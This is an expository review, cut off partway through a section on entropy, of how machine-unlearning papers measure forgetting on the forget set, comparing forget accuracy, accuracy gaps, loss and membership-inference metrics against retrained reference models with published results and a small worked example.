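# How machine-unlearning papers measure forgetting on the forget set

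## What a forgetting metric has to be compared with

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. Privacy law prompted much of the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a model can retain traces of that data after a company deletes the files. Developers also use unlearning to remove mislabelled, poisoned, outdated or copyrighted material. Anyone who uses an unlearning method needs evidence that it worked, and research papers mostly provide measurements on the forgotten examples.

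Measuring forgetting involves three sets of data and three models. The *forget set* contains the training examples whose effect on the model should be removed. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data, whose effect should stay. The *test set* contains examples of the same kind that were not used in training. The *original model* is trained on both the forget set and the retain set. An unlearning method starts from this model and produces the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* is trained from random weights on the retain set alone. The simplest metric is *forget accuracy*, the share of forget-set examples that a model labels correctly.

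### Why retraining is the usual reference

A model retrained from scratch without the forget set contains nothing learned from it. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses retraining to define correct deletion. A method is exact if it returns the model that retraining would produce, certified if it comes with a proof that the two models are statistically close, and heuristic if it has no guarantee. Most methods for deep networks are heuristic. Some take a few training steps to push the model away from the deleted data, and only measurement can show how far the model has moved.

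Retraining for every deletion request would make forgetting metrics unnecessary, but it is too expensive for large models. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Some exact schemes need less computation than full retraining. One of them, SISA, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and retrains only the models whose shards contain data to be deleted. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) points out that SISA saves no computation when the forget set is spread over all the shards. The paper describes a 2023 competition in which 1,121 teams had to remove some users' face images from a model that predicts age. The organisers capped the running time at roughly a fifth of what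 retraining would take.

A retrained model to compare with is therefore missing in just the cases where unlearning is most useful. Researchers usually get round this by testing a method on models small enough to retrain. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) instead estimate how a retrained model would do on the forget set. They run their method until the error on the forget set is about as high as it will go, then measure the model's error on held-out examples with the same mix of classes. They use that error as their estimate and go back to the saved copy of the model whose forget-set error is closest to it. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a statistical test on the unlearned model's outputs that needs no retrained model.

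A bad score on the forget set is very easy to produce, so it has to be compared with a reference. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) studies engagement recognition, and its forget set is every clip of certain people. It notes that an update can ruin the predictions on those clips and leave the model no closer to one retrained without them.

Some papers also question the retrained model as a reference. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) uses one throughout but denies that it is a "gold-standard oracle", because the retain set may contain information correlated with the forget set, the reference depends on one training recipe, and other models trained on the same data would be equally valid. Kurmanji and colleagues report two objections from earlier work. Training on two datasets with no example in common can give almost identical weights,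 so reaching the retrained weights does not prove that a model has forgotten. Retraining with different settings also gives different models, so a model may have forgotten the data without matching one particular retrained model. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls the choice of reference "somewhat arbitrary", since any useful models not influenced by the forget set would serve, though it mostly uses retraining. These objections are strongest against comparing the weights of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model, and much weaker against comparing the outputs of several models of each kind.

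### Three goals and their target values

Papers use the word "forgetting" for at least three goals, often without saying which one they mean. One is to match the retrained model. Another is to treat forgotten examples like examples the model never saw. The last is to give no useful answer on the forgotten examples at all. Each goal sets a different target for the same metric, as forget accuracy shows in three published experiments:

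| Forget set | Original model | Target: match the retrained model | Target: treat as unseen | Target: no useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% of the images | 100% | 94.28% | 93.81% | 0% (always wrong) or 10% (guessing) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, random 1% of the images | 99.96% | 61.48% | 60.89% | 0% or 0.5% |
| Lacuna-10, 100 images of one person | 100% | 84.7% | 89.7% | 0% or 10% |

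The figures for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which contain everyday images in 10 and 200 classes, come from *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026). *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) reports errors for Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities, which are converted here to accuracies. The "unseen" column gives the retrained model's accuracy on the test set, and the guessing rates are one divided by the number of classes.

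The two targets, matching and treating as unseen, are nearly the same in the first two rows because a random sample of the training data, once left out of training, is in effect more test data. On Lacuna-10 they are five points apart, because the forgotten images all show one person while the test set covers all ten. Held-out images of that same person would be a fairer comparison, which is why Kurmanji and colleagues use held-out data with the same class mix as the forget set.

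The "unseen" goal can be checked without retraining, by comparing the unlearned model's behaviour on forgotten examples with its behaviour on unseen ones. But Georgiev and colleagues point out that an unlearning method can pass this check by turning the model into a random classifier, which behaves the same on both groups. Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one exposes this failure.

Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the best error on the forget set depends on the reason for unlearning. If the forget set's labels reflect a bias, the model should never predict them, so the highest possible error is best. For user privacy, the error should be only as high as the retrained model's, because a model that does conspicuously badly on someone's photograph can reveal that the photograph was once in the training data. Golatkar and colleagues call this kind of exposure the "Streisand effect".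 They saw it when they fine-tuned a model on random labels for the forget set. The model's predictions on the forgotten images clustered around chance, unlike a retrained model's, which made those images stand out.

Several papers nevertheless treat lower forget accuracy as better without further conditions, which can mislead depending on which examples are removed. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes class-wise forgetting, which removes every example of a class, from random data forgetting, which removes examples scattered over the training set. A model retrained without a class has no examples of that label to learn from, and in the whole-class experiments of Golatkar and colleagues its error on the forget set was 100%. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) gives zero as the ideal forget accuracy for removed classes, which matches the retrained model's accuracy.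 *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also removes whole classes, so it can safely require an effective method to substantially reduce forget accuracy. That rule would be misleading for a random sample of CIFAR-10, where a method that reached zero would miss the retrained value by 94 points. *OFMU* (2025) calls lower accuracy on the forget set better for its CIFAR experiments, and its definition of the metric doesn't include the retrained model's accuracy as a target.

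For some requests there is no retrained model to match, even in principle. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of making a language model forget harmful behaviour such as help with bomb-making. Somebody has to decide whether that includes general chemistry, and the decision is a policy about outputs that doesn't correspond to a definite list of training examples. They would keep the term "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified forget set, and use other names for making an answer less likely, scrambling the model's internal representations, overwriting a fact or training the model to refuse. They add that even when there is a forget set, a model that always refuses to answer questions about it can score lower than the retrained model, which may still get an answer partly right from its other knowledge. Benchmarks for language models differ a good deal in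 whether they allow for this.

### The formal definition

The standard way to make "matches the retrained model" precise is (ε, δ)-unlearning, which borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, so that D∖F is the retain set. Train(D) is the model that comes out of training on D, and Unlearn is the unlearning method. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models, both of these hold:

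Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[Train(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ R] + δ

R can be the set of all models with any given yes-or-no property, such as labelling a certain photograph correctly. The chance that unlearning produces a model in R and the chance that retraining does may differ by at most a factor of e^ε plus a small allowance δ. If 40% of retrained models label the photograph correctly, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, then between 35.3% and 45.2% of unlearned models must also label it correctly. When ε and δ are both zero, the two chances are equal for every property, and the unlearning is exact.

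The definition uses probabilities because training is random. A different random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, which produces a slightly different model. The definition therefore compares the distribution of models that unlearning could produce with the distribution that retraining could produce. ε is defined for these distributions, not for a single model, so estimating it takes many trained and unlearned models. A single unlearned model may happen to resemble a retrained one even if the method is poor, and two retrained models will differ even though both are correct.

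Versions of the definition differ in scope. Triantafillou and colleagues fix one dataset and one forget set, to suit their competition, while Georgiev and colleagues state it for every possible forget set. A method can meet the narrower condition and still fail on a different forget set. Yoon and colleagues give a more general form that allows any measure of distance between the two distributions, as long as the distance stays below a chosen tolerance and retraining remains the baseline.

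The set R can also describe the inside of a model, since the definition covers the weights and everything computed from them. Most published metrics use only outputs. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguishes closeness in parameters from closeness in behaviour. Close weight distributions guarantee equally close behaviour, but close behaviour does not guarantee close weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model one can build another that gives the same outputs on every input but whose hidden layer still contains all the original model's features, connected to the output by weights of zero. A metric computed from outputs can therefore show that a method has failed to match the retrained model, but even a perfect score does not show what the hidden layers contain.

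### The quantities behind the metrics

A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. "The model's output" below means this list of probabilities.

*Cross-entropy loss* for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Its average over the forget set is the *forget loss*.

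*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how far one list of probabilities, q, is from another, p. It is defined as KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)), where i runs over the classes. It is zero only if the two lists are identical, and swapping them generally changes the value, so a paper has to state their order. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* doesn't depend on the order because it compares both lists with their average, m. It equals ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m) and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. Khan and colleagues use it to compare the outputs of unlearned models with those of their retrained reference.

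*Membership inference* means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. In the version that Hayes and colleagues adapt to unlearning, a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a forgotten example or one that the model never saw. The attacker has to say which it is, and being right half the time is no better than guessing.

### A running example

A small invented case lets us compare the metrics on the same models. A classifier has four classes, and the forget set has four examples. The table gives the probability that each model assigns to the correct class. The rest is split equally among the other three classes.

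| Forget example | Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned model A | Unlearned model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

On example 2, for instance, the retrained model gives 0.70 to the correct class and 0.10 to each of the others.

The original model has almost full confidence on all four examples because it trained on them. The retrained model's values vary, as they would in practice. Example 1 might be an ordinary picture with many similar ones in the retain set, so a model can get it right without training on it, while example 4 might be an unusual picture that a model can only get right by memorising it. Unlearned model A has the retrained model's four values in reverse order, so it has low confidence on the ordinary picture and high confidence on the unusual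 one. Unlearned model B gives every class the same probability on every example. Each column represents a single training run, so the table can be used to compare models but not to estimate ε.

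## Accuracy on the forget set

A classifier's label for an example is the class to which it gives the highest probability. In the running example, the original model labels all four forget-set examples correctly. The retrained model labels three correctly, including example 3, where the correct class has a probability of only 0.40 but the others have 0.20 each. It gets example 4 wrong because it gives the correct class 0.10 and the others 0.30 each. Unlearned model A is also right on three of the four, though not the same three. Model B gives all four classes equal probability, so if ties are broken at random, it will be right a quarter of the time on average.

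### The formulas and their names

For a model M and a forget set F:

forget accuracy = (number of examples in F that M labels correctly) ÷ (number of examples in F)

unlearning accuracy = 1 − forget accuracy

accuracy gap = |forget accuracy of the unlearned model − forget accuracy of the retrained model|

Under this definition, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) use in *Challenging Forgets*, "unlearning accuracy" is an error rate. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses nearly the same name, "unlearn accuracy", for accuracy on the forget set. Falcao and Cordeiro (2025), in *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning*, also define unlearning accuracy as accuracy on the forget set and say that lower values are better, but their results table gives 5.21% for a model retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10, which can only be an error rate. The quickest way to tell which quantity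 a table reports is to check the retrained model's row. For a random sample of CIFAR-10, a value near 95% is accuracy and a value near 5% is error. The gap between the unlearned and retrained models is the same size either way, so it is safer to compare across papers.

"Forgetting rate" is even more ambiguous, because it names two measurements that don't use the same data. A survey by Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025), *How Secure Is Forgetting?*, defines it as a relative drop in accuracy:

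forgetting rate = 1 − (forget accuracy after unlearning ÷ forget accuracy before unlearning)

The survey credits this to the 2022 journal version of a paper whose earlier version defines something else. In that version, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Forget*, run a membership inference test on the forget set before and after unlearning, and compute

forgetting rate = (AF − BF) ÷ BT

BF and AF are the numbers of forget-set examples that the test classifies as non-members of the training data before and after unlearning. BT is the number it classifies as members before unlearning. The result is the net share of examples that moved from member to non-member.

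To apply this to the running example, suppose a simple membership test classifies an example as training data whenever the model gives the correct class a probability above 0.80.

| | Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned model A | Unlearned model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Unlearning accuracy | 0% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Accuracy gap | 25 points | 0 points | 0 points | 50 points |
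| Forgetting rate, as a drop in accuracy | 0% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Forgetting rate, by membership test | 0% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Model A's forgetting rate is 25% or 75%, depending on the definition. Model B has the highest rate under both definitions, although its accuracy is much further from the retrained model's than A's is. Liu and colleagues interpret a rate of 100% as complete success, but the retrained model in the example reaches only 75%, because the test wrongly counts its confident answer on the ordinary picture as a sign of training. They report an average above 90% for their own method, but without the rate for a retrained model, a reader can't tell whether that is too low, too high or about right.

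### Averaging the gap with other scores

Many image-classification papers combine the accuracy gap with three other differences from the retrained model:

average gap = ¼ × (forget gap + retain gap + test gap + membership gap)

The first three terms are absolute differences in accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and the test set. The fourth is the absolute difference in a membership score, typically the share of forget-set examples that an attack classifies as not in the training data. The average is near zero only if all four differences are small, so a method can't score well just by ruining the model.

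The average gap can be small even when the gap on the forget set is large. In one experiment in the SalUn paper, Fan and colleagues report an error of 3.02% on the forget set, against 9.47% for the retrained model, a gap of 6.45 points. The other three gaps are 1.86, 0.36 and 1.49, so the average is 2.54. The gap in retain accuracy adds little to the average in such tables because almost every reasonable method keeps retain accuracy close to 100%.

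Average gaps from different papers are often not comparable. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a membership score plus three accuracies when it removes random examples and four when it removes a class. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* reports results with both the membership attacks of earlier papers and a stronger recent one, and the choice of attack changes the membership score.

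The order of averaging also affects the reported gap from retraining. For one method on CIFAR-10, Falcao and Cordeiro give a mean forget-set error of 5.19% over five runs, and 5.21% for retraining. The means differ by 0.02 points, but they report a gap of 0.45. They probably took the absolute difference in each run before averaging, so that runs above and below the target didn't offset each other. Both procedures are defensible, but comparing the means makes this method look more than twenty times closer to retraining.

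### What value to aim for

A retrained model's accuracy on the forget set depends on how much it can learn about the forgotten examples from the retain set. Its accuracy is about 0% when the forget set is a whole class, and close to its test accuracy when the forget set is a random sample. In five experiments with random removal in the SalUn paper, the retrained model's forget accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 94.0% and was always within one point of its test accuracy.

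Golatkar and colleagues tested both cases in 2019, and their table of errors shows how much the target matters. They removed either 100 images of one class or the entire class, and averaged over three random seeds. The figures are percentages of the forget set that each model got wrong:

| Model or method | 100 images, Lacuna-10 | 100 images, CIFAR-10 | Whole class, Lacuna-10 | Whole class, CIFAR-10 |
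|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Retrained model (the target)** | **15.3** | **19.3** | **100** | **100** |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Training to raise the loss on the forget set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Training on random labels | 6.0 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 88.1 |
| Deleting the class from the output layer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
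| Adding noise to the weights (Fisher) | 8.0 | 23.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Adding noise to the weights (variational) | 8.0 | 6.3 | 100 | 100 |

Deleting the class from the output layer gives 100% error on the forget set in every column, which matches the retrained model exactly when the forget set is a whole class. When the forget set is only 100 images, the error is 85 points higher than the retrained model's on Lacuna-10 and 81 points higher on CIFAR-10, because the model can no longer recognise any image of the class, including those it should keep. Fine-tuning on the retain set leaves the error too low, because the model still has the 100 images perfectly memorised.

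Fisher noise came closest to the target on the 100 CIFAR-10 images, with an error of 23.3%, four points above it. The retrained models' errors had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across the three seeds, so that gap is too small to distinguish the method from retraining. But the same noise raised the error on the retain set from 0% to 8%, and test error was 19.8%, compared with 14.6% for the retrained model.

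No simple rule gives the target accuracy when the forget set falls between a random sample and a whole class. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with models that answer questions about images, the retrained model still answers 77–85% of the forget-set questions correctly because it can infer some answers from the retained data.

The target accuracy also depends on how the retrained model is trained. When Falcao and Cordeiro added a stronger form of data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the retrained model's error on the forgotten tenth of CIFAR-10 fell from 5.21% to 4.34%. A fair comparison therefore requires training the original and retrained models the same way. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) trained their original model for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and the retrained model for 35. The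 retrained model's test accuracy was 85.91%, compared with 89.87% for the original. Some of that difference may come from the shorter training rather than the missing data. If so, the unlearned model has to imitate the effect of shorter training as well as the effect of removing the data.

For class removal, a paper also has to say whether its test set includes the removed class. Golatkar and colleagues left it in, so the retrained model's test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 21.1%. *SEMU* (2025) reports 92.47% test accuracy for a model retrained without one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Its test set must leave that class out, because a model that gets every image in one class wrong can't exceed 90% on the full test set.

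### Lower accuracy or a smaller gap

Recent papers still differ in how they score the result. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses the absolute gap to the retrained model as its primary metric. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues use the signed gap, subtracting the unlearned model's accuracy from the retrained model's. A positive value means over-forgetting, and a negative value means the model still gets too many forgotten examples right. The variants of their method range from +2.90 to −3.86 points on the forget set. Absolute values would hide that the variant at +2.90 needs a gentler update and the one at −3.86 needs a stronger one.

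Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, treat lower forget-set accuracy as better. They ask whether unlearning works better on a model that has gone through "grokking", a sudden improvement on unseen data long after the model has fitted its training data. Their forget sets contain 15% or 50% of the images in two CIFAR-10 classes. The rest of both classes stays in the retain set, so a retrained model should still recognise many of the forgotten images, but their main results table doesn't include a retrained model's accuracy for comparison.

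One improvement they highlight is a fall in forget accuracy from 25.07% to 3.70% for a small convolutional network, which is below the 10% that guessing would give. Unlearning reduced the network's test accuracy from 64.87% to 27.93% and its retain accuracy from 100% to 27.37%. The low forget accuracy is part of this severe damage to the model.

On the paper's larger network, the scoring rule could reverse the ranking of two methods. One method leaves forget accuracy at 79.48% and test accuracy at 81.87%, which is roughly what retraining might produce. Another lowers forget accuracy to 47.11%, with test accuracy at 75.99%. The second method is clearly better under "lower is better" but would probably be worse under the gap, though only a retrained model could settle this. The forget-accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence for the paper's main claim that grokked models are easier to unlearn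 from, but they don't refute it, and the claim also rests on better retain and test accuracy.

When the forget set is a whole class, the two rules agree because the target accuracy is zero. *SEMU* reports an error of 31.69% on a removed CIFAR-10 class after fine-tuning on the retain set. The retrained model's error is 100%, so fine-tuning is 68.31 points short under either rule.

### How the choice of forget set changes the result

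Most experiments remove a random sample. *Challenging Forgets* instead searches for the examples whose removal has the least effect. The search alternates between two steps: it runs an unlearning method on the currently selected examples, then shifts the selection towards examples on which the unlearned model still has a low loss. Fan and colleagues call the final selection the worst-case forget set. They compared it with random sets of the same size, a tenth of CIFAR-10, averaging over ten trials:

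| Method | Forget-set error, random | Average gap, random | Forget-set error, worst case | Average gap, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 5.28% | 0 | 0.00% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 5.08% | 2.00 | 0.00% | 1.37 |
| CF-k (fine-tuning the last layers only) | 0.02% | 4.36 | 0.00% | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 12.42% | 9.91 | 0.01% | 0.82 |
| SalUn | 1.48% | 1.89 | 0.96% | 24.51 |
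| Boundary shrinking | 5.72% | 6.84 | 29.75% | 37.22 |

SalUn has the smallest average gap on random sets but one of the largest on the worst-case set. CF-k moves from the middle of the table to first place, though it forgets no better. On random sets it gets almost every forget-set example right, while the retrained model gets 5.28% wrong. On the worst-case set the retrained model gets everything right, so CF-k's high accuracy now matches it. A method that changed nothing would also have an accuracy gap of about zero there.

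The rest of the training data already teaches what the selected examples teach. In a test on celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, many of the selected examples showed blond women, a common combination in that dataset. Fan and colleagues describe such examples as the hardest to unlearn, but one could equally say that removing them leaves little to change in the model's labels. Either way, accuracy on them can reveal over-forgetting but not a failure to forget. For example, boundary shrinking assigns wrong labels to the forgotten examples, and the resulting model misclassifies 29.75% of them.

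SalUn's poor average on the worst-case set comes almost entirely from the membership term. Its accuracy gap is under one point, but the attack classifies 96.43% of the forgotten examples as unseen for SalUn and 0% for the retrained model. The 0% is wrong for every example, since the retrained model never trained on any of them. SalUn still scores badly because the membership term measures how far its result is from the retrained model's.

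Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, object to random forget sets for a related reason. They argue that a random sample has the same distribution as the remaining data, so it carries no meaningful additional information and there is nothing to remove. They test the removal of classes and subclasses instead. Their argument holds for general patterns, such as what a cat looks like, but not for individual examples. On a random sample of CIFAR-10, the original model gets close to 100% right and the retrained model about 95%, so the original model labels roughly one example in twenty correctly only because it trained on that example. This memorisation is what matters to a person who asks for their own photograph to be deleted.

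### Reaching the target without unlearning

Seo and colleagues also show how easily a model can reach the target accuracy for a removed class. They took an image classifier trained on all the classes and froze everything except its last layer, which converts an image's internal features into a score for each class. Then they fine-tuned that layer on a small part of the retain set. Accuracy on the removed class fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the same as for a retrained model.

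This works because none of the fine-tuning images has the removed label. With each image, training lowers that class's score a little, until the model never picks it. The features don't change because the layers that compute them are frozen. When the researchers trained a new last layer on the CIFAR-10 features, with the removed class included, it recognised 92.9% of that class, the same as for the original model and well above the 65.4% for a retrained one. They point out that setting the removed class's constant term in the last layer to minus infinity is even simpler and guarantees an accuracy of 0%.

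Fine-tuning one layer gave lower forget accuracy than fine-tuning the whole network, even though it changed no features. Fine-tuning the whole network left 40.2% accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class but moved the features somewhat closer to those of a retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise finds that models with low forget accuracy can retain recoverable information in their internal representations. Khan and colleagues find that shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions can bring out knowledge that remains despite low forget accuracy.

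Even as a comparison of outputs, the accuracy gap is incomplete, because errors on different examples cancel. Let u(i) be 1 if the unlearned model labels example i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let r(i) be the same for the retrained model. With n examples,

accuracy gap = |Σ (u(i) − r(i))| ÷ n

disagreement = Σ |u(i) − r(i)| ÷ n

The accuracy gap sums the per-example differences before taking the absolute value, so a +1 on one example can offset a −1 on another. In the running example, model A is wrong on example 1, the ordinary picture, which the retrained model gets right. It is right on example 4, the unusual picture, which the retrained model gets wrong. These differences cancel, so the accuracy gap is 0 points even though the two models differ on half of the forget set.

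The same thing happens with real models. In the experiment by Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues, the best variant's overall test accuracy is 0.64 points below the retrained model's. Its accuracy on individual classes ranges from 3.0 points below the retrained model's (for deer) to 2.2 points above (for dogs). The average absolute difference over the ten classes is 1.56 points, more than twice the overall difference.

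Reporting disagreement, or at least accuracy by class, would reveal this. But two models retrained with different random seeds also disagree on some examples, so disagreement needs to be compared with a baseline from several retraining runs. The organisers of the 2023 competition on face images compared the accuracy gap with a score based on distributions over many models. Accuracy also doesn't measure the model's confidence in a correct answer. On example 3, the retrained model's confidence in the correct class is 0.40 and model A's is 0.70, but both answers count as correct.

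### What the check is good for

Measuring forget accuracy takes only one pass of the forget set through the model, with no attack to train and no access to the weights. The exact gap to a retrained model's accuracy can only be computed by retraining, but when the forget set is a whole class or a random sample, that accuracy can be estimated well without retraining.

A large gap is good evidence that something has gone wrong, and its direction shows what. If accuracy on a random sample is still near 100% when test accuracy is 94%, as with CF-k, the model has kept what it memorised. In the class-removal experiments of Seo and colleagues, SCRUB left 50.2% accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class, and CF-k left 70.8% on a removed CIFAR-100 class, down from 76.8% in the original model. These results can be rejected without further tests.

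Forget accuracy can be low because unlearning worked or because the whole model was damaged, so *Learning with Unlearning* also reports accuracy on the retain and test sets. With the last-layer trick of Seo and colleagues, accuracy on the remaining classes stayed at 92.8% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 59.1% to 41.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. Khan and colleagues found that aggressive updates could push forget accuracy below the retrained model's level, make retain accuracy collapse and reverse the ranking of methods. This happened mainly at the largest learning rate, the setting for how far each training step moves the weights. They recommend comparing forget accuracy with the retrained model's at several learning rates, and relying on it only for models that have not collapsed. Of the 170 models that met their conditions, 132 moved closer to the retrained model in forget and retain accuracy, but 159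 moved further from it in their internal activations.

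## Loss and confidence on the forget set

Loss reflects differences in confidence that accuracy does not. In the running example, the original and retrained models both classify the ordinary picture (example 1) correctly, but their losses are 0.01 and 0.11.

| Loss on forget example | Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned model A | Unlearned model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.39 |
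| 2 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 1.39 |
| **Forget loss (mean)** | **0.01** | **0.92** | **0.92** | **1.39** |
| Mean absolute difference from the retrained model | 0.91 | 0 | 1.38 | 0.92 |

Model A again looks perfect because its average forget loss equals the retrained model's. The last row takes the difference on each example before averaging, and A does worst on this measure, further from the retrained model than the original model is.

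### Why loss has no upper limit

Unlike accuracy, loss has no upper limit, so a few extreme values can dominate the mean. Loss is 4.61 when the probability of the correct class is 0.01, and 9.21 when it is 0.0001. If nine of ten examples in the forget set still have the original model's loss of 0.01 and the tenth has a loss of 9.21, the mean is 0.93. This is close to the retrained model's 0.92, even though unlearning hasn't changed the loss on nine of the ten examples.

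Many unlearning methods deliberately raise the forget loss. Ordinary training updates the weights to lower the loss, while *gradient ascent* updates them to raise it on forget-set examples. In both cases, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. This gradient shrinks as p approaches 1, so ordinary training slows down. Gradient ascent lowers p, which makes the gradient larger, so the process doesn't stop on its own.

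For this reason, *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves plain gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 unlearning methods for language models. When the researchers ran it anyway, the loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps and the model's output became noise. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that ascent on cross-entropy loss can also make a network's weights and gradients grow without bound.

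In practice, researchers combine gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and keep the ascent weak. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* takes smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set. For one baseline in their larger experiments, Kurmanji and colleagues gave the forget loss a weight of 0.0001 and the retain loss a weight of 0.9999. They warn that training soon explodes if the forget loss has too much weight. The final forget loss depends on such settings and on when training stops, so a high value is not evidence of thorough forgetting.

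### The missing-targets problem

The right loss for a forgotten example is the loss a retrained model would have on it. Gradient ascent should stop when it reaches that loss, but the value differs between examples and is unknown without retraining. Georgiev and colleagues call this the *missing targets* problem and credit Hayes and colleagues with identifying it.

In the running example, the loss should rise from 0.01 to 0.11 on the ordinary picture and to 2.30 on the unusual one. A method that raised all four losses at the same rate would pass 0.11 long before it reached 2.30. If it stopped when the mean loss matched the target mean, every example would have a loss of 0.92, which is too high for examples 1 and 2, about right for example 3 and too low for example 4.

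Loss on some forget examples should hardly rise, because the model can learn the same thing from similar retained examples. Georgiev and colleagues point out that retraining without the forget set can also raise the loss on retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones. A method that raises the loss on every forget example and holds it steady on every retained example would therefore fail to match a retrained model in both cases.

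Georgiev and colleagues tested SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, on CIFAR-10. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's, while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to them. For each image in a random sample, Georgiev and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of retrained models. They then tracked how likely the unlearned models' average output was under that distribution as unlearning went on. Different images reached a good match at different times, and for many forgotten images the match then got worse.

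*FaLW* (2026) defines a model as over-forgetting an example if its probability for the correct class is below the retrained model's by more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10, model A over-forgets examples 1 and 2, and model B over-forgets examples 1, 2 and 3. *FaLW* argues that any method with access only to the forget set is prone to over-forgetting because it has no proper stopping condition. Training on wrong labels, for instance, keeps pushing the correct class's probability towards zero, and this push weakens as the probability falls but never reverses.

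Georgiev and colleagues made overshooting rare by training the model to match the outputs of a model retrained without the forget set, which gives each example its own target. A real user has no retrained model to match, so the paper's practical method estimates that model's outputs.

A method that only raises losses may not bring each example to its target loss, even when the targets are known. Hayes and colleagues tried to make a language model forget 100 random strings by gradient ascent. At each step they left out every string whose log-probability had already fallen to the average for models that never saw it. The log-probabilities of many strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string. When the researchers stopped, a membership test could still identify forgotten strings with over 75% accuracy.

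Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, trace such failures to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets, which means a method can't change the model's behaviour on one without affecting the other. For logistic regression, they show that combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can produce a model further from the retrained one than the original model was.

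Because the best stopping point is hard to predict, *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) recommends running a membership test after every epoch of unlearning, not only before and after. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on retained data to make it forget random strings. The strings were hardest to identify after two epochs, but by the tenth they were as easy to identify as before unlearning, a change that a single measurement would miss.

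### Entropy and the Streisand effect

Loss measures confidence in the correct class. *Entropy* measures how spread out the whole output is, whichever class is correct:

entropy = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

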